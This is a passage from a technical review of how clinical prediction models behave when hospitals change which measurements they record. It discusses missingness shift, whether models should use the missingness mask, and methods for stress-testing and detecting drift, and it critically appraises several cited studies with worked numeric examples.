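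The relation between features and death may also have differed. Zhou and colleagues list seven features with large weights in the models trained at each hospital, and six have weights of opposite sign at the two hospitals. A change in missing rates can flip a sign when features overlap, and with fewer than 300 deaths per hospital, some of the weights must be noisy. But a shift in missingness alone seems unlikely to explain so many reversals.

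This test shows that the formula is dangerous when its assumptions fail, but it provides little evidence of how well the formula works in the situation it was made for. Zhou and colleagues suggest using it after a sudden change in clerical practice, when the patients before and after are similar and the missing values come from a blanket policy. One example would be a new question on an intake form. They had no real data of that kind, so they have not shown that the method works in practice.

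A developer can at least check for the most obvious failure before using the method. Some features, such as a patient's ward or age band, are almost never missing, so their shares should be nearly the same in source and target. If they aren't, the patients have changed and the ratios for the other features can't be trusted. Data from the two hospitals would have failed this check on ward type alone.

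When the ratios don't help, the hospital can try to collect the missing values directly. Wu, Dahlem and colleagues (2023), in *Collecting data when missingness is unknown*, propose a method for gathering data when under-reporting hides which values are missing. For a fact like smoking, a clerk could ask a random sample of the patients with a recorded zero. Unlike the ratio, the answers would reveal the missing rate itself, even if the patient population had changed.

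## Whether a model should use the pattern of measurements

A model that uses the mask can become less accurate when the measurement policy changes, because the meaning of a test order depends on that policy, as in the lactate example. Suppose a hospital has 200 patients who look ill, 40% of whom will deteriorate, and 800 who look well, 5% of whom will deteriorate. Nobody records how a patient looks, but doctors order a certain blood test for everyone who looks ill and for nobody else. If the hospital starts testing everyone, the risk for a patient with a result falls from 40% to 12%, although no patient has changed.

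In this example, two models are trained under the old policy, and neither uses the value of the result. One uses the mask and predicts a risk of 40% for patients with a result and 5% for the rest. The other ignores the mask and predicts 12% for everyone. The errors below are Brier scores, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (lower is better).

| Policy | Risk with a result | Risk without one | Error using the mask | Error ignoring it |
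|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test patients who look ill | 40% | 5% | 0.086 | 0.106 |
| Test everyone | 12% | no such patients | 0.184 | 0.106 |

Using the mask lowers the error by about 0.02 under the old policy and raises it by about 0.08 under the new one. It therefore lowers the average error only if less than a fifth of the model's predictions come after the policy change.

### Two targets

Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima (2026), in *Prediction with Missing Data*, describe this as a choice between two things that a model can try to predict. With $x_{\text{seen}}$ for the recorded values and $\xi$ for the mask, they are

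$$\text{mask-unconditional: }P(Y\mid x_{\text{seen}}),\qquad\text{mask-conditional: }P(Y\mid x_{\text{seen}},\xi)$$

The mask-unconditional target is the risk among all patients who have these values, whether or not anyone measured them, while the mask-conditional target is the risk among only those who also have the same gaps in their records. The two are equal if the mask adds no information beyond the recorded values, as when doctors order a test based only on a recorded fever.

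Their example is a model that predicts severe brain injury after an accident, partly from whether the patient takes blood thinners. A badly injured patient may be unable to say. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 200 of 1,000 patients take blood thinners, and that 30% of them have a brain injury, compared with 10% of the others. Staff fail to get an answer from half of the patients with a brain injury and a tenth of those without one.

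| Recorded answer | Patients | Mask-conditional risk | Mask-unconditional risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes blood thinners | 156 | 19% | 30% |
| Doesn't take them | 688 | 6% | 10% |
| No answer | 156 | 45% | 14% |

The mask matters here even for patients with complete records, because being able to answer is a good sign in itself.

The case for the mask-conditional target is that it uses more information, so under a stable policy the lowest achievable error can't be higher. In this example it is 0.100, compared with 0.118 for the mask-unconditional target. It is also easier to estimate. Every recorded value comes with its mask, so a developer can fit a separate model to the patients with each mask, without assuming anything about why values are missing. (In practice, rare masks leave too few patients for this.)

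The mask-unconditional target is useful because it doesn't depend on the measurement policy. Suppose the hospital starts looking up every patient's prescriptions in a pharmacy database. Blood-thinner users with a recorded answer now have a 30% risk, as the mask-unconditional model predicts, but the mask-conditional model still predicts 19%.

But the change harms the mask-conditional model much less here than in the blood-test example. Its error rises to 0.118, compared with 0.114 for the other model. The mask reduces error before the change by almost five times as much as it increases it afterwards, so using it would lower the average error even if most predictions came after the change. A developer's choice therefore depends on how much the mask helps today, which masks the new policy will produce, and how wrong the old model will be about patients who have them.

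### What immunity assumes

Catoire and colleagues write that a consistent mask-unconditional prediction is unaffected by missingness shift. This is true of the target, but a model reaches the target only if several conditions hold.

First, the change has to be a pure missingness shift. It isn't one if measuring affects the outcome, for example because a test result leads to earlier treatment. Second, the error can change even when the target doesn't. Under the old policy, the mask-unconditional model gives patients reported to use blood thinners a 30% risk, when only 19% of them are injured.

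The developer also has to estimate the target from records with gaps. The records contain only 156 blood-thinner users, 30 of them injured. The rest are somewhere among the patients who gave no answer. In this example a developer can work out how many there are, because whether staff got an answer depended only on the injury:

- Among injured patients who answered, 30 of 70 take blood thinners. Applying that share to the 70 injured patients who didn't answer adds 30 users.
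- Among uninjured patients who answered, 126 of 774 take them. Applying that share to the 86 who didn't answer adds 14 users.

That makes 200 users and 60 injuries, the correct rate of 30%. Multiple imputation, a standard method that fills in each gap several times with plausible values, does much the same if it takes the outcome into account.

This calculation assumes that whether a value is missing may depend on the recorded values and the outcome, but not on the missing value itself. Catoire and colleagues prove that this is enough if the developer fits the model only to patients with known outcomes and if further conditions hold on why the other outcomes are missing. Nobody can check the main assumption from the records. If blood-thinner users were also less willing to answer, the true risk among them could be anywhere from 12% to 44%, and the records would look the same.

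A model can depend on the mask even when the mask is not one of its inputs. A developer who discards every patient with a missing value and fits a model to the rest gets the mask-conditional risks for complete records, 19% and 6%. Filling gaps with a fixed value, such as the average, often has a similar effect, because a flexible model can learn that most patients with a lactate of exactly 1.73 were never tested. Many models that supposedly ignore the mask therefore use it indirectly, which makes experiments on whether to use it hard to interpret.

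Catoire and colleagues confirmed in simulations that methods using the mask came close to the mask-conditional optimum under every missingness mechanism they tried, while multiple imputation reached the mask-unconditional optimum only when its assumptions held. They did not simulate a change of measurement policy, so only the argument supports the claim of immunity to such a change.

They also applied the methods to 678 accident patients in Bordeaux, of whom 21.7% had severe injuries. Separate models for each mask had a Brier score of 0.165, compared with 0.228 for multiple imputation and 0.299 for multiple imputation with the mask added. Predicting 21.7% for every patient would score 0.170, which is better than both imputation methods, including the one that used the mask, so these results are not strong support for using the mask. Catoire and colleagues suggest that the last method did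 badly because it lacked interaction terms, but even a crude regression should roughly match a constant prediction, so something else probably went wrong.

The raw counts from Bordeaux are more informative. Of the 121 patients with no record of whether they had low blood oxygen, 40% had severe injuries, compared with 18% of the others. Catoire and colleagues had suggested that staff might skip the oxygen measurement in patients who look stable, which would have produced the opposite pattern. Even experts can't safely guess what a missing measurement means at a particular hospital.

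### Weekday models for weekend patients

Jeanselme and colleagues argue that ignoring the measurement process makes a model less accurate and less robust to a new measurement policy. To test this, they used the fact that hospitals run differently at weekends. For 31,692 intensive-care patients in Boston, they used the results of 21 laboratory tests from the first 24 hours to predict survival after that. Patients admitted at weekends had fewer glucose tests on average than those admitted on weekdays (2.46 compared with 3.32) but more calcium tests (1.69 compared with 1.45).

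They proposed a model that learns to predict the staff's behaviour as well as the patient's survival. A recurrent network reads the test results, the masks and the times between tests, and condenses them into a summary. Three smaller networks then use that summary to predict how long the patient will survive, when the next tests will take place and which tests they will be. Training minimises a weighted sum of the three losses,

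$$L=(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{survival}}+\alpha\left(w_1L_{\text{timing}}+w_2L_{\text{mask}}\right)$$

where $\alpha$ is 0.1 or 0.3, and $w_1$ and $w_2$ keep the two extra tasks in balance. The hope is that a summary that has to serve all three tasks will depend less on accidental links between test orders and survival.

Information about the measurement process clearly improved predictions when training and test patients were drawn at random from the whole week. The metric was the C-index, the probability that a model correctly identifies which of two patients will die sooner (0.5 is chance). Adding the mask and the time since the last test raised it from 0.727 to 0.744. A simpler model that used only each test's last result improved from 0.720 to 0.748 when it was also given the number of times staff had run each test. The joint model scored 0.739, so the extra tasks brought no gain under a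 stable policy.

To test the effect of the shift, they trained one version of each model on weekday patients and another on weekend patients, with equal amounts of data, and tested both on weekend patients. The transfer loss is the absolute difference between the two scores. They then repeated the comparison, testing both on weekday patients.

| Model | Uses the measurement process | Trained on weekdays | Trained on weekends | Transfer loss | Transfer loss, weekend to weekday |
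|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint model | yes | 0.703 | 0.703 | 0.011 | 0.004 |
| Mask and time features | yes | 0.697 | 0.693 | 0.011 | 0.013 |
| GRU-D | yes | 0.672 | 0.692 | 0.020 | 0.004 |
| Last results and test counts | yes | 0.687 | 0.703 | 0.017 | 0.010 |
| Sequence of results | no | 0.674 | 0.687 | 0.016 | 0.021 |
| Hourly averages | no | 0.669 | 0.680 | 0.015 | 0.004 |
| Last results | no | 0.666 | 0.681 | 0.015 | 0.009 |

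The claim that ignoring the process harms transfer rests largely on the difference between 0.011 and 0.016 in the first loss column. The standard deviations there are about 0.01, so chance could easily explain it. The measure also counts random differences in either direction as losses, so the joint model has a transfer loss of 0.011 even though it scored 0.703 with either training set. A model that lost nothing would get about the same figure. The model with mask features did slightly better after the transfer, and that counts as a loss too.

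GRU-D and the model with test counts, which both use the process, have the two largest losses. In the weekend-to-weekday direction, the standard deviations are smaller (0.003 to 0.005), and the sequence model that ignores the process does lose the most. But the model with hourly averages also ignores the process, and it loses as little as the joint model.

An earlier version of the experiment suggests the opposite. Jeanselme, Peek and colleagues (2022), in *DeepJoint*, used 30,834 patients from the same hospital and 17 tests. When they moved models from weekend to weekday patients, the C-index for survival over seven days fell by 0.010 for the model that used only the last results, 0.033 for the one with mask features and 0.036 for the one with test counts. They explained at the time that a model that doesn't use the measurement process is affected less when the process changes. An early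 form of the joint model with mask features did well in this test too, and its C-index rose by 0.004.

The shift was also small, and it involved more than a change in testing policy. Weekend patients were sicker (15.2% died, compared with 12.7% on weekdays), so some of the losses may come from the patients rather than the policy. The experiment included only patients who had each test at least once in the first day, so it covers changes in when and how often staff test, but not a hospital that drops a test or extends it to everyone. All the patients came from one hospital, where the same laboratory and many of the same doctors probably work on both weekdays and weekends.

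Jeanselme and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for the joint model, a theorem from research on adversarial attacks. For a network that predicts $M$ outcomes, it says that the change in loss after a small change in the input is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{M}\left(1+\frac{2}{M}\sum_{u=1}^{M}\sum_{v<u}\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(g_u,g_v)}{\operatorname{Cov}(g_u,g_u)}\right)}$$

where $g_u$ is the gradient of the loss for outcome $u$ with respect to the input. If the gradients are unrelated, the double sum is zero and three outcomes reduce the change to $1/\sqrt3$, or 58% of its size with one outcome. If they are perfectly correlated, the extra outcomes don't help at all.

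This theorem gives little support to the claim about measurement policies. It holds only for infinitesimal changes, and Jeanselme and colleagues accept that differences between medical settings are unlikely to be that small. It also applies equally to any additional outcome with unrelated gradients, so it is an argument for extra tasks in general. In the weekend-to-weekday test, predicting only the timing of tests gave the same loss as the full joint model (0.004), while predicting only which tests came next gave 0.010. If only the number of tasks mattered, those two should have done about equally well.

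The results still support a weaker claim, that using the measurement process probably gained more than it lost for a mild change at one hospital. A model's accuracy after the change matters more to a hospital than how much accuracy it has lost. On weekend patients, the weekday versions of the joint model and the mask-feature model scored 0.703 and 0.697, while the three models that ignored the measurement process scored between 0.666 and 0.674.

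### Mask features at another hospital

Testing a model at a different hospital is harder. Singh, Sato and Ohkuma (2021), in *On Missingness Features in Machine Learning Models for Critical Care*, trained recurrent networks with and without a mask on 48,336 intensive-care records. For sepsis, they trained on one American hospital system and tested on another.

| Task | Tested at | AUROC with the mask | AUROC without it |
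|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | same hospital | 0.842 | 0.830 |
| Stay of more or less than three days | same hospital | 0.814 | 0.737 |
| Sepsis, from the complete record | another hospital | 0.907 | 0.889 |
| Sepsis, predicted every hour | another hospital | 0.757 | 0.766 |

The mask helped most with length of stay, an outcome that depends partly on hospital policy. It also helped identify sepsis from complete records at the second hospital. Singh and colleagues conclude that mask features don't stop such models from generalising.

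That conclusion is less reassuring than it sounds. A complete record includes the tests that doctors ordered after they began to suspect sepsis, so its mask partly reveals a diagnosis that someone had already made. A hospital that wants an early warning needs the hourly predictions, and there the mask didn't help. The model with the mask raised the alarm earlier for patients who did develop sepsis, but it also raised more false alarms, especially after the second day. (The difference in AUROC is small enough to be chance.)

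The sepsis records come from a 2019 competition that kept a third hospital system hidden from the entrants. Singh and colleagues report that scores dropped substantially on that system, and that they fell more for models with elaborate mask features than for those with a simple mask or none. The entries differed in many other ways, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it is consistent with the idea that a model can overfit to one hospital's measurement habits.

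### One predictor for every mask

Some methods try to benefit from the mask without depending on how often each mask occurs. *Prediction with Incomplete Data under Agnostic Mask Distribution Shift* (Zhu, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) starts from the result that if values are missing completely at random or at random, the best predictor for each mask stays the same when the policy changes. A model that learned all these predictors would need no data from the new policy. There are usually too many masks to learn each predictor separately, so the paper's method, StableMiss, uses a neural network that takes the mask as input and outputs the parameters of the predictor. StableMiss is thus an adaptive model $f(x;\theta(c))$ with the mask as its context.

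For example, suppose two instruments always give identical readings, and the outcome equals 2 times the first reading plus 3 times the second. When the second reading is missing, the weight on the first should rise from 2 to 5, because the missing reading would have had the same value.

A network can learn to base this rule on the wrong missing value. Suppose that in the training data the second reading and the potassium result are almost always missing together. The network may then learn to raise the weight on the first reading when the potassium result is missing, which works nearly as well in training. If the hospital later stops ordering potassium tests but keeps both instruments, the network gives the first reading a weight of 5 even though the second reading is present, and counts the same information twice.

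StableMiss reduces this risk by reweighting the training cases to make the entries of the mask as unrelated to each other as possible. It also weakens, as far as possible, the links among the features and, if gaps depend on recorded values, those between the features and the mask. Rare cases with potassium missing but both readings present then count for more. As with group C, reweighting can't help if there are no such cases.

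Zhu and colleagues tested the method on house sales near Seattle by deleting values from 16 features. They trained the models with about half of the values missing and tested them with other proportions missing. The table shows typical errors in dollars (the root mean squared error). It includes StableNet for comparison, a method that reweights cases but doesn't adapt to the mask.

| Missing in the test data | StableMiss | StableNet | StableMiss trained at the test level |
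|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 355,000 | 423,000 | 209,000 |
| 50% | 329,000 | 414,000 | 329,000 |
| 90% | 831,000 | 952,000 | 482,000 |

StableMiss beats StableNet at every level of missingness, but a change in measurement policy still harms it considerably. When the share of missing values falls from 50% to 10%, its error rises slightly, even though it has much more information. A version trained at the 10% level makes much smaller errors, so the new policy has cancelled all the improvement that the better data should have brought.

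The most realistic test used average traffic speeds on 1,343 roads in the Chinese city of Chengdu. Between the first and second halves of 2018, the share of missing values fell from 37% to 23%, possibly because of more and better sensors. When trained on the first half and tested on the second, StableMiss had a typical error of 11.8 km/h, compared with 14.0 for StableNet and up to 16.1 for the other methods. Gaps caused by broken or absent sensors may be fairly close to the random gaps that the theory requires, but gaps caused by doctors' decisions about which tests to order usually aren't. If those decisions depend on something that nobody recorded, no single predictor for each mask is best under every policy.

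### Training on random masks

A developer can also hide values at random during training, so that the model learns from many different patterns of missing data. *SHIFT* (Yavuz, Erdur and colleagues, 2026) does this for a model that predicts cancer survival from genetic data, where the number of genes tested varies widely between laboratories. Each time the model processes a patient in training, the method hides a random number of genes, from zero up to half of them. The model is a transformer whose attention skips missing genes, so their values never need to be filled in.

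If the training records are complete and the developer hides values at random, the gaps carry no information about survival, so the best prediction for each mask is exactly the mask-unconditional one. The developer doesn't have to assume anything about why values are missing, because the developer created the gaps. If the records already have informative gaps, hiding more values at random doesn't remove the information in the original gaps.

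In the main test, on a type of lung cancer, Yavuz and colleagues trained models on 470 patients with data on 197 genes, then tested them on 102 patients from an American centre that had measured only 22 of those genes. These are the C-indices when each method averages five versions of its model.

| Method | C-index at the new centre |
|---|---|
| Transformer, random masks in training | 0.570 |
| Transformer, no random masks | 0.555 |
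| Cox regression, gaps filled with averages | 0.570 |
| Cox regression, gaps filled from similar patients | 0.496 |
| Best method trained only on the 22 shared genes | 0.528 |

Random masking did no better than a decades-old regression method with missing values replaced by averages. Its practical advantage is that it doesn't require choosing how to fill in missing values, a choice that made a large difference to the regression. But none of these scores is far above chance, and with 102 patients a difference of 0.015 means very little. Yavuz and colleagues chose to hide up to half of the genes because that setting worked most consistently across their cohorts, including those they used for testing. With up to three quarters hidden, the score fell to 0.542, below the result without masking.

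Random masks may also help in other ways, though the evidence again comes from small cohorts. On a brain cancer dataset with no missing genes, masking during training raised the C-index at a German centre from 0.501 to 0.567, perhaps because the model relied less on any single gene. Adding the 102 patients with incomplete data to the lung-cancer training set raised the C-index on another cohort from 0.602 to 0.629.

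Yavuz and colleagues point out that their masks are random, while real differences between centres follow fixed patterns. A developer who knows which gene panels other centres test could use masks that match those panels, which would make training more like deployment.

### When the reason for the gaps changes

The tests on house prices mostly changed how much data was missing, whereas Ferrini, Lachi and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GNNs and Missing Features*, changed why it was missing. They used graph neural networks, which predict something about each item in a network, such as a sensor or a patient, from its own features and those of its neighbours. In training, half of the values were missing, and either high values or values that revealed the right answer were more likely to be missing. In testing, 0%, 25% or 50% of the values were missing, chosen randomly. This imitates a move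 from selective reporting by patients to automatic data collection.

In most cases, the networks did worse when 25% of values were missing at random than when 50% were missing in the same way as in training. As with the house prices, more complete data didn't make up for the change in measurement policy.

Ferrini and colleagues expected that a network given the mask might be especially vulnerable, since it could learn to rely on gaps that later carried no information. They report that it generally still outperformed the other leading methods, including several that fill in missing values from neighbouring items. This is probably because the other methods assume that gaps are unrelated to the missing values. That assumption was false in training, so their filled-in values were already biased. For example, high readings were more likely to be missing, so an average of the remaining readings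 was too low. A network with the mask could at least treat filled-in values differently from real ones.

This is encouraging for the mask, but the four datasets were small (430 to 2,000 items each), and neighbours can partly make up for a missing value, which isn't possible with ordinary patient records. The shift also went only one way, from informative gaps to random ones or none. A policy change can be worse. If a hospital stops testing its most stable patients and later, during a staff shortage, stops testing those too ill to move, a missing result goes from a good sign to a bad one, and a model that uses the mask will rate the sickest patients as the safest.

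## Testing for context shift and detecting it in use

A hospital can do much of its checking before it deploys a model, using old records that already have outcomes. It can simulate the shifts it expects and measure how well the model performs under them. Unexpected shifts appear only once the model is in use, often weeks before outcomes are known, so the hospital also needs a way to detect them in unlabelled records.

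### Reporting error by context

The basic test is to report the error separately for each ward, age band or other context. When the context is the pattern of measurements (the mask), Yao and colleagues recommend reporting the error for different masks and for the worst group. Most masks are too rare to report separately, so in practice a developer would group them, for example by whether staff ordered a lactate test.

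When groups are small, the worst group's measured error tends to overstate its true error. Suppose a model's true error rate is 10% in each of 20 groups, and the test data contain 50 patients from each. By chance alone, the highest measured error rate will average about 18%. A developer can avoid this bias by finding the worst group in one half of the test data and measuring its error in the other half.

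A breakdown by context covers only the contexts in the test data. If the test patients come from the same wards and years as the training patients, the results don't show how the model would perform under a new measurement policy.

### Training under one policy and testing under another

Yao and colleagues recommend a stress test, in which the developer trains a model under one measurement policy and tests it under another. A hospital may already have two policies in its records, such as weekdays and weekends, or the months before and after a change to its admission panel. It can also create a second policy by deleting results, but only one that measures less. To learn the effect of giving everyone a certain test, the hospital would have to do so for a few weeks.

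Error can rise in such a test because the model has less information or because it adapts wrongly. Training a second model under the new policy helps separate these causes. Suppose an adaptive model errs on 10% of patients under the old policy and 18% after staff stop ordering a blood test (all numbers are invented). If a model trained without the blood test errs on 13%, lost information explains 3 of the 8 extra points, and retraining could recover the other 5. A hospital considering the ratio-based adjustment for missingness shift can try it in the same evaluation before relying on it.

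Some models need missing values filled in. Yao and colleagues advise developers to check the method that does this by hiding known values and comparing the filled-in values with the real ones. This is useful, but it tests the method only on values that somebody measured. If doctors order lactate tests mainly for sick patients, a method may reproduce the hidden results well and still give healthier, untested patients values that are too high. Yao and colleagues therefore also recommend repeating the analysis under different assumptions about why values are missing, at least when the goal is to estimate an effect.

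Another check is to retrain the model without the mask as an input. If the error rises, the mask was helping. A developer should make this comparison under both policies, because in the earlier example of a test that doctors ordered for patients who looked ill, including the mask lowered the Brier score by 0.02 under the old policy and raised it by 0.08 under the new one.

The mask is hard to remove completely, because a flexible model can often recognise a filled-in value, and XGBoost learns a default branch for missing values at each split. Yao and colleagues recommend disabling those default branches too. Otherwise the error may stay the same only because the model still has the information the developer meant to remove.

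### A score for the worst shift

Yao and colleagues propose to summarise such tests in a single robustness score. For a family $\mathcal{Q}$ of possible shifts,

$$RS(f;\mathcal{Q})=\sup_{D\in\mathcal{Q}}\left[R_D(f)-R_{\text{test}}(f)\right]$$

where $R_D(f)$ is the model's risk under shift $D$ and $R_{\text{test}}(f)$ is its risk on the ordinary test data. The score is the largest increase in risk that any shift in the family can cause, so a high score is bad, despite the name.

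The score depends heavily on the choice of family. Yao and colleagues suggest using all distributions of contexts within a certain distance of the original one. If a developer measures that distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard choice, any distribution that includes a group absent from the original is infinitely far away, so the family excludes it. Other distances allow new groups, but someone then has to find out how often the model errs on them. A family that varies only the distribution of contexts also misses changes in what a context means, such as when staff start to mark sicker patients "for observation".

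Even with a good family, the score does not show whether adapting is still worthwhile, so the developer also has to run the same test on a pooled model.

| Model | Error under the old policy | Error under the new policy | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 10% | 18% | 8 points |
| Pooled | 14% | 15% | 1 point |
| Advantage of adapting | 4 points | −3 points | |

If this is the worst shift in the family, the adaptive model scores 8 points. It would score the same if the pooled model's error had risen to 19%, but adapting would then still be the better choice. Here, adapting has gone from a 4-point gain over the pooled model to a 3-point loss.

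Comparing the two models' scores doesn't solve the problem. The adaptive model errs on 5% of group A and 20% of group B, and the pooled model errs on 8% and 14%. If B's share can rise from 10% to at most 30%, the adaptive model's score is 3.0 points and the pooled model's is 1.2. The adaptive model has the lower worst-case error, 9.5% against 9.8%, even though the scores make the pooled model look more robust.

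A more useful figure for this decision is the worst difference between the two models,

$$\sup_{D\in\mathcal{Q}}\left[R_D(f_{\text{adaptive}})-R_D(f_{\text{pooled}})\right]$$

It is −0.3 points for groups A and B, so adapting helps under every shift in that family, but it is at least 3 points in the table above, so adapting can hurt in that case.

### Perturbing a prompt and shifting a mask

Small changes to a prompt can alter an in-context learner's answers. Yao and colleagues argue that perturbing a prompt tests an in-context learner in the same way that shifting the mask tests an explicit adaptive model. This is true of some perturbations, but not of reordering the examples, which is the most common one.

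If the context examples are independent patients, their order carries no information, so any change in the model's prediction when they are reordered is an error. Hiding a measurement does remove information, so the right prediction usually changes. In the example of the two instruments that always agree, losing the second reading should raise the weight on the first from 2 to 5. If both readings are 1, a model that kept the weight at 2 would look stable but predict 2 instead of 5.

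A reordering test should therefore measure how much the predictions change, which would ideally be zero. A masking test should measure the model's error and compare it with the error of a model trained under the new policy.

Yao and colleagues' definition of routing stability fits this distinction. Routing stability is how much a model's choice of parameters changes under perturbations that should leave its behaviour unchanged. Their examples include reordering a prompt and relabelling an equivalent measurement policy, much as the Boston hospital did when it gave heart rate a new item code. For an in-context learner, the counterpart of masking is deleting a column from the context examples and the query. Explicit models and in-context learners can therefore share the same tests, as long as the developer separates perturbations that preserve information from those that remove it.

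### Choosing a method on the wrong kind of gaps

Developers also use test results to choose between methods, and a mismatch in patterns of missing data can lead them to choose the wrong one. Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) measured how large this problem is in *The Effect of Missingness-Pattern Mismatch on Method Selection for Time-Series Classification*. They trained three standard classifiers to classify sequences of measurements, using complete data from 64 datasets. They then deleted 5% to 30% of the values from the validation data, which they used to pick a classifier, and from the test data. The gaps were either scattered points or one continuous block, and the researchers filled them by straight-line interpolation.

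When the validation data had the wrong kind of gap, the chosen classifier's accuracy (averaged over classes) was 1.14 points lower than when the gaps matched. It was lower on 49 datasets and higher on seven. The loss was negligible with 5% of values missing and reached 2.46 points with 30% missing.

Most of the loss came from choosing a classifier on blocks and deploying it on scattered gaps, which lowered the score by 1.84 points. The opposite mistake lowered it by 0.44 points, which could be chance. Zhao and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that the difference arose because MiniRocket was usually the best classifier on scattered gaps. Validation on blocks more often selected a different classifier, which then scored 10 to 15 points below the best one. On blocks, MiniRocket was the best less often but rarely far behind, so choosing it by mistake did little harm.

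The mismatch changed the choice of classifier in 35.5% of comparisons. The new choice was worse in 58% of those and better in 37%, so a changed choice is a poor measure of harm. Even when the gaps matched, the chosen classifier was on average 2.06 points below the best of the three on scattered gaps and 2.49 points below it on blocks, probably because the validation sets were small.

These losses are modest, but the gaps were random and none of the classifiers used the mask. A hospital choosing between a model with a mask and one without would probably face larger losses, because its gaps carry information that a new measurement policy can change. It should at least compare the models on records with the gaps it expects in deployment.

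### Estimating error at a new hospital in advance

A hospital that wants to adopt another hospital's model has no outcomes of its own from using it, but it does have patient records. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, show how to estimate the model's error there in advance. Their method corrects for a different mix of patients, and for outcomes that the original hospital knows only for patients whom it chose to test. The expected loss at the new hospital is

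$$\psi=\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\left[\frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}\cdot\frac{D}{\pi(x)}\cdot L\right]$$

where $L$ is the model's loss on a patient and $D$ is 1 if the old hospital tested that patient and 0 otherwise. The probability of testing a patient with features $x$ is $\pi(x)$, and $p_{\text{old}}$ and $p_{\text{new}}$ are the frequencies of those features at the two hospitals.

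For example, suppose 80% of the old hospital's patients are young, and it tests half of its young patients and a tenth of its old ones. The model is wrong for 5% of young patients and 20% of old ones. Out of 100 patients, the hospital has outcomes for 40 young and 2 old ones, so the observed error rate is about 5.7%. If half of the new hospital's patients are old, each young outcome gets a weight of $(0.5/0.8)/0.5=1.25$ and each old one a weight of $(0.5/0.2)/0.1=25$. These weights raise the estimated error rate to 12.5%.

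That estimate is very noisy because it depends on two heavily weighted patients. Ulichney and Coston reduce the noise by also fitting a model of the expected loss. They average the model's predictions over the new hospital's patients and use the weighted outcomes only to correct the model's errors. In tests with real patient features and simulated outcomes, this method had the least bias at all three hospitals with a different patient mix. Its typical error was among the lowest, although simpler corrections did about as well at two of the three.

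The method assumes that the recorded features explain who gets tested, and that outcomes depend on those features in the same way at both hospitals. When Ulichney and Coston broke either assumption in simulations, every method they tried became increasingly biased. So the method is a good way to anticipate a different mix of patients, but not a change in how outcomes depend on the recorded features.

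### Alarms that allow for permitted changes

Models in use are usually monitored with a statistical test of whether recent and old inputs come from the same distribution. Such a test can raise many useless alarms. *Context-Aware Drift Detection* (Cobb and Van Looveren, 2022) gives the example of a camera whose old data cover day and night. Every batch of night images differs from the old data as a whole, so the test would raise alarms all night. A less sensitive test would avoid these alarms but also miss real problems.

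One solution is to let the user name a context that may change, such as the time of day. The test then compares recent night images only with old night images. It should raise an alarm for an owl in a batch of daytime images, but not for an owl at night.

With a context such as age, few cases match exactly, so the method weights cases by similarity. It sets aside some contexts $c_1,\dots,c_m$ from the recent data and calculates

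$$\hat t=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left\|\hat\mu_{\text{old}}(c_i)-\hat\mu_{\text{new}}(c_i)\right\|^2$$

Here $\hat\mu_{\text{old}}(c)$ and $\hat\mu_{\text{new}}(c)$ summarise the distributions of old and recent cases in contexts like $c$. The squared distance between them is the maximum mean discrepancy, the measure that CRUMB uses to match context examples to queries. The average runs over recent contexts, so the test concentrates on the situations where the model is now used.

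To decide whether $\hat t$ is large enough for an alarm, Cobb and Van Looveren reassign the labels "old" and "recent" many times and recalculate the statistic each time. They train a classifier to estimate how likely a case is to be recent given its context, and draw the new labels with those probabilities, so a night image remains more likely to be labelled recent. Shuffling the labels at random, as in an ordinary test, would destroy the permitted difference in context.

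In simulations where only the context had changed, the new test kept its false alarms at the intended rate, while ordinary tests gave far too many after even a slight change. On photographs from six broad classes, with the model's predictions as the context that was allowed to change, the new test was better than an ordinary one at detecting changes within one or two classes. When three or more classes changed, the two tests did about equally well.

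A hospital could use this method to watch for new measurement policies by monitoring the mask with the ward as context. The method would then raise an alarm for a new admission panel but not for a busy month in maternity. The old data must include every context in the recent data, so a new ward needs a separate check.

The shift from mostly group A to an equal mix of A and B almost doubles the adaptive model's total error. A detector that treats the group as permitted context will correctly raise no alarm, because nothing has changed within either group, so the hospital still needs to count how often each context occurs.

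### CALD, an alarm for tabular foundation models

Drift detectors flag changes in the data, but a hospital mainly wants to know whether the model has got worse. *When to Trust a PFN* develops Calibrated Anchor-Loss Disagreement (CALD) to detect such a decline in TabPFN and TabICL.

1. Set aside an anchor set of labelled cases from the same population as the context examples.
2. Take a batch of other familiar cases (128 in the tests) and note which class the model predicts for each.
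3. Adjust the decoder, the last layers of the network, for 50 steps. The aim is to get the anchor cases right while contradicting the model's original predictions on the batch.
4. Record the loss on the anchor set, restore the original weights and repeat with another familiar batch. Fifty rounds show which losses to expect when nothing has changed.
5. In deployment, do the same with a batch of new, unlabelled cases. Raise an alarm if the anchor loss falls in the lowest 5% of the recorded range.

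The adjustment in step 3 minimises

$$L=\underbrace{-\frac{1}{n_a}\sum_{\text{anchor}}\log q(y\mid x)}_{\text{agree with the known outcomes}}\;\underbrace{-\,\frac{1}{n_b}\sum_{\text{batch}}\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k\neq\hat y}\log q(k\mid x)}_{\text{disagree with the model's own predictions}}$$

where $q$ is the predicted probability, $K$ is the number of classes and $\hat y$ is the model's original prediction.

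It may seem odd that a low loss triggers the alarm. If the batch resembles the anchor set, the decoder has to give opposite answers to similar cases, so the two goals conflict and the anchor loss stays high. If the batch lies in a different region of the network's internal representation, the decoder can change its answers there without affecting the anchor cases. To a first approximation, one step of size $\eta$ changes the anchor loss by

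$$-\eta\left(\|g_a\|^2+g_a\cdot g_b\right)$$

where $g_a$ and $g_b$ are the gradients of the two parts of $L$. If $\|g_a\|^2=1$ and $g_a\cdot g_b=-0.8$, the loss falls at only a fifth of the speed it would have with unrelated gradients. The paper proves that the anchor loss ends up lower for sufficiently extreme shifts. None of the ten benchmarks that it checked met the condition for the proof, but on nine of them the gradients conflicted less on shifted data, as the explanation predicts.

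The main test used 14 datasets. In the paper, a shift is harmful if accuracy falls by more than 4.8 points, which gives seven harmful shifts and seven benign ones. The table shows how often CALD raised an alarm after each shift.

| Dataset | Change in accuracy (points) | Alarms with TabPFN | Alarms with TabICL |
|---|---|---|---|
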